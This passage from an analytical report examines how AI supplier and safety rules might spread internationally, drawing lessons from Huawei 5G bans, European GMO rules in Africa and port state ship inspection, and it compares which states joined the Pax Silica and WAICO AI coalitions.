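Washington did not visibly punish Malaysia, and signed a trade agreement with it two months after the second network opened. Malaysia could have two networks because 5G networks can run side by side. A government can do much the same with AI suppliers, but it then has two sets of systems to check.

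### What predicted a ban

The Council on Foreign Relations reviewed every government's policy and found only eight outright bans besides the American one, nearly all by close allies such as Australia, Japan and Britain. Other governments, including India's, phased the equipment out without announcing a ban.

Political scientists have tested what distinguished the countries that rejected Huawei from those that accepted it. They used news reports to rate each government's position on 15 October 2021 from 1 (full use of Huawei) to 4 (full ban), covering 70 of the largest economies but excluding the United States and China. They then compared the ratings with each country's military ties to the United States, its trade and its size. The table gives their estimates for a country that is average in other respects.

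| Military tie to the United States | Chance of full use | Chance of full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Alliance or formal partnership | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest American troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most American troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms from the United States | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Largest share of arms from the United States | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Hosting American troops was the strongest predictor of a country's position on Huawei. A formal alliance was a weaker predictor, which suggests that governments gave more weight to protection they could see than to a treaty. Countries that bought more from China were somewhat more willing to use Huawei, but exports to China and trade with the United States had no detectable effect.

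These results are correlations and don't establish what caused the bans. A state that fears China may both invite American troops and distrust Huawei. The ratings also soon went out of date, since Canada banned Huawei in May 2022. Public opinion fits the same pattern, however. In a European survey by DGAP, a Berlin think tank, political distrust was a more common reason for opposing Chinese suppliers than cybersecurity or economic loss.

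The comparison of 70 states did not include existing equipment as a factor. Oxford Information Labs argued that networks already in place made an outright ban impractical for many countries. Belgium is a counterexample, since its 5G equipment was entirely Chinese at the end of 2019 and, according to Hartmann, 41 per cent Chinese five years later. Romania's Chinese share started lower, at 61 per cent, and fell only to 44 per cent. Existing equipment therefore seems to affect how much a ban costs and how long it takes more than whether a government wants one.

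### Chips as leverage, then and now

American security ties and control of chip technology spread the rule against Huawei much further than the Prague text did. Washington has the same leverage over AI, through its control of advanced chips, rented computing power and American models. If the 5G pattern holds, states that depend on American protection will be the first to accept Washington's demands about AI suppliers, regardless of how much they export to China.

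Such leverage has spread rules about who supplies and receives a technology, not about how safely it works. It also weakens as the target learns to do without the withheld supplies. Three years after the chip rule, Huawei was selling phones with advanced chips made in China.

Bans on 5G equipment are also easier to enforce than bans on AI models. A country has a handful of licensed mobile operators, and an inspector can find their masts. Operators also need the supplier for repairs and software updates, so excluding the supplier eventually removes its equipment. Once downloaded, an open-weight model needs no further help from its developer. A government can ban a Chinese model from its ministries, as some have done, but it has no practical way to find every copy on private computers.

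### Rival rules for modified crops

Genetically modified crops contain genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make maize poisonous to certain insects. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. *GMO foods and crops* (Paarlberg, 2010) compares how the United States and the EU regulate them. The United States applies its ordinary food and environmental laws, and usually lets a crop that passes the standard tests go on sale without a special label. The EU has separate laws, approvals and labels for modified products, and can refuse one without evidence of harm if the science is uncertain. Paarlberg, an American political scientist who favours the crops, notes that European science academies had found no new risks from those already on sale.

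Each side had an international forum that suited it. The EU supported the Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on modified organisms that governments adopted in 2000 and that the United States has never joined. Under the treaty, an exporter needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment of seed for planting, and the country may refuse when the evidence is uncertain. For grain that people will eat or process, the exporter need only declare that it "may contain" modified organisms.

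In May 2003 the United States challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization for failing to approve new modified crops since 1998, and Canada and Argentina brought parallel cases, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the American lawyers argued that Europe's example had led some developing countries to restrict modified products too. The EU replied that it was defending its right to assess risks before sale.

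The EU also asked the WTO panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account. According to the campaign group Our World Is Not for Sale, the panel decided that it had to consider only treaties that bound every WTO member, which the protocol did not. In September 2006 the panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals unduly and that several member states had imposed bans without a proper risk assessment, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

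The United States therefore won the case, but the ruling did little to change the rules in Africa. By 2010, South Africa and Burkina Faso were the only sub-Saharan countries that had approved any modified crop for commercial planting.

### Why African states followed Europe

African farm exports to Europe were six times as large as those to the United States, according to Paarlberg, and European buyers were often stricter than the law. By 2005, 27 of Europe's 30 largest retailers had a policy against genetically modified food, according to Greenpeace. In 2000, European companies stopped buying Namibian beef because the cattle had eaten modified maize from South Africa, and Namibia then banned such maize.

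Vigani and Olper (2012), in *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information*, tested the connection across 60 countries. They scored the strictness of written rules from 0 to 1, covering approval, risk assessment, labelling, tracing, separation from other crops and membership of international agreements. The United States scored 0.35, the EU averaged 0.69 and Japan scored 0.70. Countries that sent more of their farm exports to the EU and Japan had stricter rules, even when EU members were left out of the analysis. Because the scores cover the law as written, they are weaker evidence of what officials enforced.

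The fear of losing exports was often larger than the risk. *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?* (Paarlberg 2006) examined the 2003 exports of 16 African countries. Paarlberg counted every product that buyers might suspect of being modified, including meat and honey, and calculated the share that went to Europe, Asia or the Arab world. In ten countries, the share of farm exports at risk rounded to zero. Zambia exported about 5 million dollars' worth of such products, of which only about 200,000 dollars' worth went to Europe. His list may understate the worry, since it doesn't mention the organic baby corn that Zambian traders most wanted to protect.

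Gruère and Sengupta (2009), in *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries*, found 29 cases in 21 countries where importers' private rules had reportedly affected policy. Local traders lobbied governments, usually after a supermarket had asked them for guarantees, and organic farmers and campaign groups joined in. The importers rarely spoke to governments themselves. Kenyan tea exporters had to certify their tea as unmodified, although no modified tea exists. Gruère and Takeshima (2012), in *Will they stay or will they go?*, model a game in which an importer threatens to leave if a country holds a field trial. The regulator can't tell whether the threat is real, so it can see giving in as the safer choice.

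Besides exports, Europe influenced African rules on modified crops through aid and education. European governments gave Africa three times as much aid as the United States did, and about three times as much to the fund behind a UN programme that helped countries draft laws on modified crops. Of 23 African governments that had completed the programme by October 2006, 22 had no earlier rules, and 21 of the 23 chose the strictest option on offer. Paarlberg adds that many African officials had studied in Europe and considered its practices the best available. He disapproves of the result, but his account of how it came about does not depend on that.

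### The refusals of 2002

In 2002, drought, bad policy and AIDS left six countries in southern Africa short of food. The United States sent maize, some of it genetically modified. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, said "we will rather starve than get something toxic", according to Dawn's *Africa shies away from GM food*.

Accounts differ on how many governments refused. *Feeding the famine* (Zerbe, 2004) lists Malawi, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, found that only Zambia rejected all the maize that might be modified. The others, along with Lesotho, eventually demanded that aid agencies mill the grain first so that nobody could plant it. Milling in South Africa could add 80 dollars a tonne to the cost of distribution, and milled maize kept for three months instead of twelve. The United States declined to mill the grain at home,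 a step that officials said would double the cost of the aid.

Zambia told the UN to remove 19,000 tonnes of food aid already in its warehouses and refused another 57,000 tonnes. Together these would have fed 1.5 million people for three months. Other aid and commercial imports eventually covered the country's shortfall, but 78 per cent of Zambian households in one survey had cut the number of meals they ate. The GAO attributes late deliveries across the region partly to slow donors and bad railways, so the refusal does not explain all of that hunger.

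Zambia and Zimbabwe worried about health, local crop varieties and exports. In August the EU had said the maize was unlikely to harm people who ate it. Zambia was more cautious than this advice, partly to protect sales to European shops.

Some governments later relaxed their position. Kenya approved modified cotton for planting in 2019 and then modified maize, according to *African regulators say the continent has the appropriate legal regime* (2023), published by the Alliance for Science, which supports the crops.

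### Whether a market could carry AI rules

The stricter rules spread to Africa mainly through access to the European market, with help from aid and ready-made laws. The EU's AI Act gives Europe similar influence. It covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output, so a Kenyan firm that uses AI to screen job applicants for a German employer would have to follow it. Kenyan firms in that industry could end up following European rules without Kenya passing a law.

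Buyers could also demand more than the law requires, as the supermarkets did. If European banks refused to deal with contractors whose AI systems had no certificate, the contractors would probably press their own governments for a way to issue one. Unlike the tea exporters' paperwork, which made nobody safer, the certificate would have to measure something useful to improve safety.

But grain is easier to check than software. A laboratory can find modified genes in a cargo of maize, whereas the buyer of a translated contract or a piece of code usually can't tell which AI model produced it. Few African or Asian countries yet depend on selling AI services to Europe, so fewer exporters have reason to lobby for European rules. The crop contest is a closer parallel when it comes to help with drafting laws. Most governments in the UN programme had no earlier law on modified crops, much as most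 WAICO members have none on AI, and they generally adopted the regulatory model their helpers brought. China is now the WAICO member best placed to offer that help.

### Flags with lax rules

A ship must register in a country and fly its flag, and that country, the flag state, is responsible for certifying that the ship is safe. Many owners chose states such as Liberia and Panama, which charged little tax and let them hire cheap foreign crews. Some registries also enforced safety rules weakly. The companies were forum shopping, and a registry that became stricter could expect to lose customers.

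In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage but had not certified the ship. Governments already had international conventions on ship safety but did not enforce them adequately. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed a memorandum in Paris in which each promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports.

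The memorandum relied on every coastal state's existing power to set conditions for ships that enter its ports. It was not a treaty, and no flag state outside the group had to agree to it. Inspectors apply the safety conventions even to ships whose flag states have not ratified them, so an owner gains nothing in a European port by choosing such a flag.

### What happens in port

An inspector first checks a ship's certificates and general condition. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the ship in more detail, including its fire doors, lifeboats and crew contracts. The owner must fix small faults by a deadline. If a fault makes the ship dangerous, the port detains it until the owner has repaired it, and every day of waiting costs money. Ships detained repeatedly can lose access to the whole region.

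The authorities share their results through a common database and use them to choose which ships to inspect next. They also grade flag states on white, grey and black lists, according to how often ports detained their ships. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) contains these lists and a separate ranking of the private organisations that certify ships on behalf of flag states. Ships under a black-listed flag are likely to face more inspections and a greater risk of a ban, so careful owners avoid that flag. This gives registries that want their business a reason to become stricter, although nobody has asked for their consent.

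In 2025, 4.18 per cent of inspections under the Paris memorandum ended in detention, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024. Bans rose to 19, according to the Paris MoU (2026). Fire safety accounted for 16.8 per cent of the faults, more than any other area it highlighted.

Similar agreements now cover most of the world's coasts. The Tokyo memorandum's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows that members carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 while their detention rate fell. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* puts the detention rate there at 9.07 per cent, the highest since the region's present inspection system began. Canada belongs to both the Paris and the Tokyo groups, which also run joint inspection campaigns with a shared subject and questions. Overlapping membership and joint work clearly spread a method here, though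 among authorities that had already agreed on the underlying rules.

### Whether inspection works

Detention rates alone cannot settle this, because a rising rate may mean that ships are getting worse, that inspectors are stricter or that the database is better at identifying bad ships. The long-term trend is more encouraging, as the Paris rate fell from above 9 per cent in 2000 to about 3 per cent in 2019, before the recent rise.

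The Tokyo group takes the fall in both accident and detention rates as proof of its success, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But newer ships and better navigation could have lowered both rates. Studies of individual ships are more convincing. In 2008 Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff used about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of faults fell by more than 60 per cent from one inspection to the next. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses matched some 183,000 inspections with accident records and estimated in 2007 that each inspection lowered a ship's risk of a very serious accident by about 5 per cent. Inspections were not randomly assigned in either study, so other causes may explain some of the improvement.

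Inspection also reaches only the ships that come into port. In May 2026 the Paris group's committee acknowledged that it could do little about dangerous vessels that avoid its ports, according to Crew Mirror's *Paris MoU Targets Fraudulent Certificates in Maritime Sector*. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reported that the committee also discussed a growing number of ships with false registrations and certificates. Forum shopping has not ended, and some owners now avoid the strict ports or register their ships falsely.

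### A port for AI

Ship safety standards took hold through inspection, backed by the threat of losing access to ports. The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Office, which can now test models and fine foreign developers. A group of middle powers would get a similar effect by requiring models to pass a shared test before their governments buy them. Like the Paris memorandum, this arrangement would need no treaty, because each government already controls what it buys.

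Italy has, in effect, detained an AI system as a port detains an unsafe ship. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Italy obtained these changes from a foreign developer without the American government's consent.

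AI testing still lacks much of what the port inspectors had. They enforced detailed conventions that most shipping nations had already accepted, while governments have agreed on AI principles but not on which tests a safe model must pass. An inspector can check whether a fire door closes, but a model can give different answers to the same question, and scorers in the testing network's exercises disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. Countries have no common database yet that lets them rely on each other's test results. Developers also replace models every few months, whereas a ship sails for decades and an inspector can return to it.

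### Software without a port

A ship can be inspected when it enters harbour to deliver its cargo, but a model on a server in Virginia can answer a user in Lusaka without being inspected there. A government can order the developer to withdraw the service or order internet companies to block it. An order to the developer works best when the company has staff, customers or money in the country, which is why Italy could get OpenAI to respond and a much smaller market might not. Some users will get round a block with software that hides their location.

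Data centres could play the role that ports play in ship inspection, because the state where one stands can inspect it and hold its owner responsible for the models running there. But a developer can serve the same customers from another country, often with little delay, so the state could inspect only the developers that chose to stay.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. When Italy's regulator acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model and run it. A port can hold a ship until the owner repairs it, but no authority can recall copies of a model from thousands of computers, and a corrected version replaces the faulty one only where users choose to install it.

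Modified seed is like an open-weight model in that anyone who has it can make more. For this reason, several African governments accepted American maize only as flour, which cannot be planted. Offering a model through a website is similar to milling, since people can use the model without holding anything they could copy or alter. But they then depend on whoever runs the website, and many middle powers want open models so that they can avoid this dependence.

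The most important inspection of an open-weight model has to happen before release, and usually only the developer's home government can require it. The strongest open-weight models now come from China. Other states can test the models after release and warn their own users, but a middle power that wanted a say before release would have to get it from the Chinese government or the developers.

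## How membership lines up with chips, aid and trade

In the contest over 5G equipment, a country's military ties to the United States predicted its position on Huawei much better than its exports to China did. The same is roughly true of membership in the two AI coalitions. Of the 24 states known to have signed the Pax Silica Declaration besides the United States, 23 have a formal defence tie with Washington. Only three of the 36 named WAICO signatories other than China have one. Trade, Chinese infrastructure deals and access to chips separate the two groups less well.

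### Fifteen middle powers compared

The table is current as of 5 December 2026. The trade column gives each country's largest single-country partner for goods in 2024, from national customs figures. "Signed" under Belt and Road means the government signed a cooperation document and has not publicly withdrawn. The chip tier comes from the American rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced.

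| Country | Coalition | Largest trading partner | Belt and Road | US defence tie | 2025 chip tier | Advanced American chips now | Large AI investment from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Pax Silica | China | Signed | Treaty ally | Top | No licence | Amazon, $5bn |
| Australia | Pax Silica | China | No | Treaty ally | Top | No licence | Amazon, $13bn |
| Chile | Pax Silica | China | Signed | Rio Treaty | Middle | No licence | Amazon, $4bn |
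| Singapore | Pax Silica; invited to WAICO | China | Signed | Security partner | Middle | Licence for most buyers since November 2026 | Amazon, $9bn |
| UAE | Pax Silica | China | Signed | Major defence partner | Middle | 35,000 approved in 2025; listed buyers exempt since July 2026 | Microsoft, $15bn |
| India | Pax Silica | United States, narrowly | No | Major defence partner | Middle | No licence | Google, $15bn |
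| Kazakhstan | Both | China | Signed | None | Middle | Licence; some Nvidia H200s approved | Firebird, $10bn planned |
| Saudi Arabia | Neither | China | Signed | Major non-NATO ally | Middle | Licence; 35,000 approved in 2025 | Amazon, $5bn |
| Canada | Neither | United States | No | NATO | Top | No licence | Microsoft, $14bn |
| Brazil | WAICO | China | No | Rio Treaty; major non-NATO ally | Middle | Licence for most buyers since November 2026 | Microsoft, $2.7bn |
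| South Africa | WAICO | China | Signed | None | Middle | No licence | Microsoft, $0.3bn |
| Serbia | WAICO | Germany | Signed | None | Middle | No licence | None known |
| Indonesia | WAICO | China | Signed | None | Middle | Licence for most buyers since November 2026 | Microsoft, $1.7bn |
| Malaysia | WAICO | China | Signed | None | Middle | Licence for most buyers since November 2026 | Microsoft, $2.2bn |
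| Kenya | WAICO | China | Signed | Major non-NATO ally | Middle | No licence | Microsoft and G42, $1bn |

The trade column is the least informative about membership. China is the largest trading partner of twelve of the fifteen states. Of the other three, one belongs to Pax Silica, one to WAICO and one to neither.

### Why defence ties predict best

A defence tie here means a mutual defence treaty, an agreement that makes the United States responsible for another country's defence, or an official American designation such as "major non-NATO ally". The designations bring easier access to arms and training but no promise of protection. About 70 of the 191 UN members other than the United States and China have at least one of these ties.

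Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica signatory without a formal security tie to the United States. On the WAICO side, only Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan have one. Washington has designated all three major non-NATO allies, and Brazil also belongs to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence pact for the Americas. Venezuela would be a fourth if its 2019 return to that treaty counted, but the opposition arranged the return and the government rejected it.

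Counting the Rio Treaty as a defence tie makes the result look stronger than it should. Its members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but none of them has to use force, and Paraguay does not expect the treaty to bring American troops. If the treaty is excluded, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay have no formal defence tie, and the figure for Pax Silica falls from 23 of 24 to 18 of 24. Defence is still the best predictor, but by a smaller margin.

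A state's ties also predict which coalition it joins much better than whether it joins one at all. Forty-seven of the 70 states with a tie have not signed the Declaration, including France, Poland, Turkey and Canada. Saudi Arabia has been talking to Washington for most of the year. When the Emirates signed in January, Jacob Helberg said discussions on bringing in Saudi Arabia were at an "early" stage, according to EnterpriseAM.

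### Members that trade most with China

Explanations based on trade are weakest for states that joined the American coalition even though China is their largest trading partner. In 2024 there were nine: Australia, Chile, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of them have a defence tie with the United States. Where trade and defence ties pointed to different coalitions, defence ties seem to have counted for more.

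None of the nine does most of its trade with China. Chile comes closest, sending well over a third of its exports there, mostly copper that China would find hard to replace quickly. About a fifth of South Korea's trade is with China. The Declaration imposes no trade restrictions, so signing it put little of this business at immediate risk.

Heavy trade with China can also be a reason to join Pax Silica, because the Declaration's signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies". Australia saw the risk of such dependence in 2020, when China restricted imports of its barley, wine, coal and other goods after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Heavy trade might therefore push some governments towards Pax Silica and others away from it, in which case trade would show no effect on average even if it mattered to every government.

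Mineral exports do not predict membership any better. Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a data graphic with commentary, contrasts Chile, which has copper and lithium, with Indonesia, the dominant source of nickel. Both sell largely to China, yet they joined opposite coalitions. Chinese companies control most of Indonesia's nickel refining, while Chile's largest copper producers are its state company and Western mining groups.

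### Belt and Road, debt and aid

Belt and Road membership is the second-best predictor of coalition membership. Of the 36 named WAICO signatories besides China, all except Brazil have joined the programme. But about 150 countries have joined, so membership is less informative than non-membership, which applies to only about 40. Twelve of the 24 Pax Silica states are also in the programme, including Greece, Portugal and Argentina. Panama and Italy left it before they signed the Declaration.

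According to Start Magazine, Helberg presents Pax Silica as an alternative to Belt and Road, but half of Pax Silica's members have evidently not had to choose between the two. This may be because a Belt and Road document commits a government to very little. South Korea signed one in 2015 and has hardly used it.

Debt to China is a sharper measure because it involves actual money. Zambia owed China more than 4 billion dollars when it renegotiated its debts, about two-thirds of its debt to other governments, and China is the largest government creditor of Laos, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan. All four signed the WAICO agreement. But Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, is on neither list, and neither are Sri Lanka and Ecuador, both large borrowers. Chinese lending to Africa has also fallen, from almost 29 billion dollars in 2016 to about 2 billion in 2024, according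 to Boston University's database, so a government that joined WAICO hoping for new loans would be relying on China's reputation from earlier lending.

Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique and Tanzania all signed the WAICO agreement, although they were among the largest African recipients of American aid in the years before 2025. The Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in July 2025, before they signed. The loss of aid may have made a Chinese offer more attractive, but African states that kept out of WAICO, such as Nigeria and Uganda, lost American aid too.

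Very little of this money was for AI, so there is hardly any AI aid yet that could explain membership. The clearest government loan for computing among the fifteen countries in the table is a 2019 Chinese credit to Kenya of roughly 170 million dollars for the Konza data centre. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes China's 5,000 training places as being for developing countries in general. The tariff-free access that China offered 53 African states in June 2025 doesn't depend on WAICO either.

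Company investment is far larger, and it does not follow the coalitions closely. Nearly all the examples in the table are investments by American companies. In 2024 and 2025, before WAICO had any signatories, Microsoft announced large projects in five of the six countries in the table that belong only to WAICO. The amounts are smaller than in Pax Silica countries, but the Pax Silica countries are mostly richer.

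### Chips: the old tiers and the present rules

The 2025 tiers separate the two coalitions well at the top and bottom. The top tier included nine Pax Silica states and no WAICO members, while the bottom tier included nine WAICO members, among them Russia, Iran and Cambodia, and no Pax Silica states. The other 41 states in the two coalitions were all in the middle tier, so their tier does not help predict which coalition they joined. Washington also put countries in the top tier because they were close allies, so the tiers partly duplicate the measure of defence ties.

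Licence requirements follow coalition membership even less closely. American exporters can still ship advanced chips without a licence to Kenya, South Africa and Serbia, which signed the WAICO agreement, but they now need one for most buyers in Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

### Five countries' reasons

The founding texts give the official reasons for joining. South Korea and Chile signed a statement that calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to economic security. Brazil, South Africa and Serbia signed an agreement that aims, among other things, to narrow the gap in access to AI. Each country's own motives have to be inferred from its earlier policy and its circumstances.

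Japan and South Korea were chosen because they are central to advanced semiconductor manufacturing, an academic at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025). South Korea also had reasons to accept. A month earlier it had concluded a tariff deal with Washington, promising 350 billion dollars of investment. The memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China, which gives Seoul a strong interest in being a trusted partner.

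Chile signed in June 2026, three months after José Antonio Kast, a conservative who wanted closer ties with the United States, became president. Chile has minerals to offer and would like foreign companies to process more of them in the country. It joined Belt and Road in 2018 under another right-of-centre president, Sebastián Piñera, and Kast has not withdrawn from it.

Brazil's stated position is the clearest of the five. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists reducing inequalities in access among WAICO's purposes, which fits Lula's argument. Brazil had declined to join Belt and Road in 2024, so it was apparently willing to sit on a council with China but not to make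 its infrastructure plans part of a Chinese-branded programme.

South Africa made AI for development one of the themes of its G20 presidency in 2025 and pressed for African countries to get computing power and training. Pax Silica was hardly an alternative for South Africa. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, and President Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the next one, in Miami.

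Serbia tries to keep good relations with Brussels, Moscow, Washington and Beijing at once, and its motives are probably mostly commercial. It has had a free-trade agreement with China since July 2024, and Chinese companies own its largest copper mine and its steelworks. Serbia also chaired the Global Partnership on AI and hosted its December 2024 summit. WAICO was one more forum for Serbia, and there are no reports that it had an invitation from Washington.

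### How unusual is a single double member?

Kazakhstan is the only state known to be in both coalitions. One way to judge whether that is surprisingly few is to compare it with the number expected if each coalition had drawn its members at random.

The draw leaves out the two leaders and so has 191 states. WAICO has 37 members besides China. A given Pax Silica state would then have a chance of 37 in 191, or about 19 per cent, of being in WAICO as well. Over 24 states, that gives an expected 4.6 double members. The probability of exactly *k* of them is

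C(37, *k*) × C(154, 24 − *k*) / C(191, 24),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and 154 is the number of states outside WAICO. For no double members the result is 0.4 per cent, and for exactly one it is 2.6 per cent. A random draw would therefore produce one or none about 3 per cent of the time.

The Netherlands may have signed the Declaration, and the 38th WAICO signatory is still unidentified. The first three rows show that neither uncertainty makes much difference. The other rows split the states into two groups, once by Belt and Road membership and once by defence tie, repeat the draw within each group, and add the results.

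| Assumption | Expected double members | Chance of one or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Pax Silica states, 37 WAICO states | 4.6 | 3.0% |
| The same, with the Netherlands in Pax Silica | 4.8 | 2.5% |
| Only the 36 named WAICO states | 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Separate draws for Belt and Road members and others | 3.2 | about 13% |
| Separate draws for states with and without a US defence tie | 1.3 | about 62% |
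| The same, ignoring the Rio Treaty | 2.5 | about 24% |

One country belongs to both coalitions, which is about what one would expect from a random draw that accounts for defence ties. The coalitions recruit largely from different sets of countries, and this alone can explain the small overlap, even if no government felt forbidden to join both, at least before Reuters reported the American draft letter in August.

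These last two rows somewhat overstate how well defence ties explain membership, because defence ties were chosen after several columns had been compared with the known lists. A variable chosen that way will nearly always fit those lists better than it fits new cases. The next ten or twenty states to join either coalition will be a fairer test.

The number of states in both coalitions could change soon. Some public lists already show Singapore in WAICO, although according to MDDI its government was still considering the invitation in September. If Singapore accepted, two states would belong to both coalitions, and the simple random draw produces two or fewer about 10 per cent of the time. Voronoi's commentary puts "a handful" of states in both coalitions and roughly ninety countries in one or the other, but the membership lists show one state in both and 62 in one or the other.

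### Why the choices are not independent

The random draw assumes that every state could have joined either coalition, but many could not. American sanctions rule out Russia and Iran, for example. Paraguay recognises Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, which makes joining a Shanghai-based treaty body close to impossible. This may also explain Paraguay's signature, which its role in the supply chain does not.

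The United States chooses who joins Pax Silica, while WAICO is open to any state. In June, Helberg told IANS's *AI security* (2026) that the United States would expand Pax Silica "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". The Elcano Royal Institute noticed the same selectivity at the launch, when Washington wanted the Netherlands for its chipmaking machines while the EU as a whole was a guest. It thought this suited American strategy, since a fragmented Europe is easier for Washington to manage. WAICO's agreement sets no conditions about values or systems of government, according to Developing Telecoms. But Beijing aims it at poorer countries, and in November China's foreign ministry again promised to focus on cooperation with the Global South, as Xinhua reported. A rich ally of the United States could join, though WAICO has little to offer it.

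States also influence one another's decisions. Eight countries, six of them Latin American, signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June, and 28 joined China in signing the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Ministers ask what their neighbours are doing, and a summit gives everyone the same deadline. The 61 decisions are therefore much weaker evidence of a pattern than they would be if each state had decided separately.

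After August, the draft letter added direct pressure by making it riskier to join both coalitions, and recruitment to each seems to have stopped within weeks. The letter can't fully explain this, because Pax Silica had added nobody since 31 July, before the letter was reported. Washington has still been inviting states that rely on China. Its envoy Sergio Gor invited Bangladesh at the start of August, but Bangladesh, a Belt and Road member that buys more from China than from any other country, is not on the list of signatories.

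### What the pattern cannot prove

Most of the ties in the table are older than the coalitions, so membership cannot have caused them. South Korea's defence treaty, for example, dates from 1953 and Chile's from 1947. The ties may not have caused membership either. A government that fears China will seek American protection and will also want suppliers outside China, and it might have joined Pax Silica to get those suppliers even without American protection.

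Sometimes a country joins a coalition after relations with its partners have already improved. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treated India's accession as a further sign that India and the United States were resetting ties after a turbulent year. If trade with India or chip shipments to it later increase, analysts might credit the coalition with gains that came from the reset.

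Brazil and Chile show how much the columns leave out. Both belong to the Rio Treaty, trade most with China, and were in the middle chip tier. Of the two, only Chile is in Belt and Road, which would suggest that it was the likelier WAICO member. The most obvious difference between them is the politics of their governments. All six Latin American signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration had right-of-centre governments when they signed, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela had left-wing ones. The United States had also put a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025, partly over the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro.

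If party politics is behind the Latin American choices, they may not last. A new president could let a non-binding declaration lapse without any formal step, or leave the WAICO agreement unratified. Military alliances change far more slowly, so whether memberships change with governments over the next few years can show whether party politics or alliances better explain the choices.

### What research there is

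The closest statistical evidence is still the study of Huawei bans. It measured a different decision, but its results agree with the table, which makes the defence pattern somewhat less likely to be due to chance in these lists.

Tran's comparison of AI governance in South Korea, Singapore and India identifies three strategies: delaying commitment, aligning with a great power only on selected issues, and translating between rival sets of rules. It is useful for showing how such states gain influence once they are in a position to use it. It cannot show why states join a coalition, because all three countries are technically capable and signed the same declaration. An explanation would need to include countries that refused to sign. The study also predates WAICO's founding.

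The two coalitions are too small for a regression that uses all six predictors in the table. Pax Silica has 24 members, and a common rule of thumb of ten cases per variable would allow two predictors, perhaps three. Defence ties, chip tier and income also overlap so much that the results would change with the choice of variables. Double membership has only one case, so it can't be modelled at all.

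A record of invitations would be more useful than another variable. If Washington and Beijing published which states they had invited and when, researchers could compare states that accepted with similar states that declined, and so separate the coalitions' choices about whom to invite from the states' choices about whether to join. Only scattered cases are public: Singapore's invitation to WAICO, Bangladesh's invitation to Pax Silica, and the American approaches that the Dutch turned down for months.

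Tracking what changes after a country joins would help identify the effects of membership. Chile and Peru both have Pacific ports, large copper mines, a Rio Treaty commitment and China as their main customer, but only Chile has signed the Declaration. If American mineral investment or licensed chip shipments had grown much faster in Chile than in Peru by 2028, membership would be a plausible cause, provided nothing else had changed between them. Elections in either country or a separate minerals deal would make the comparison harder.
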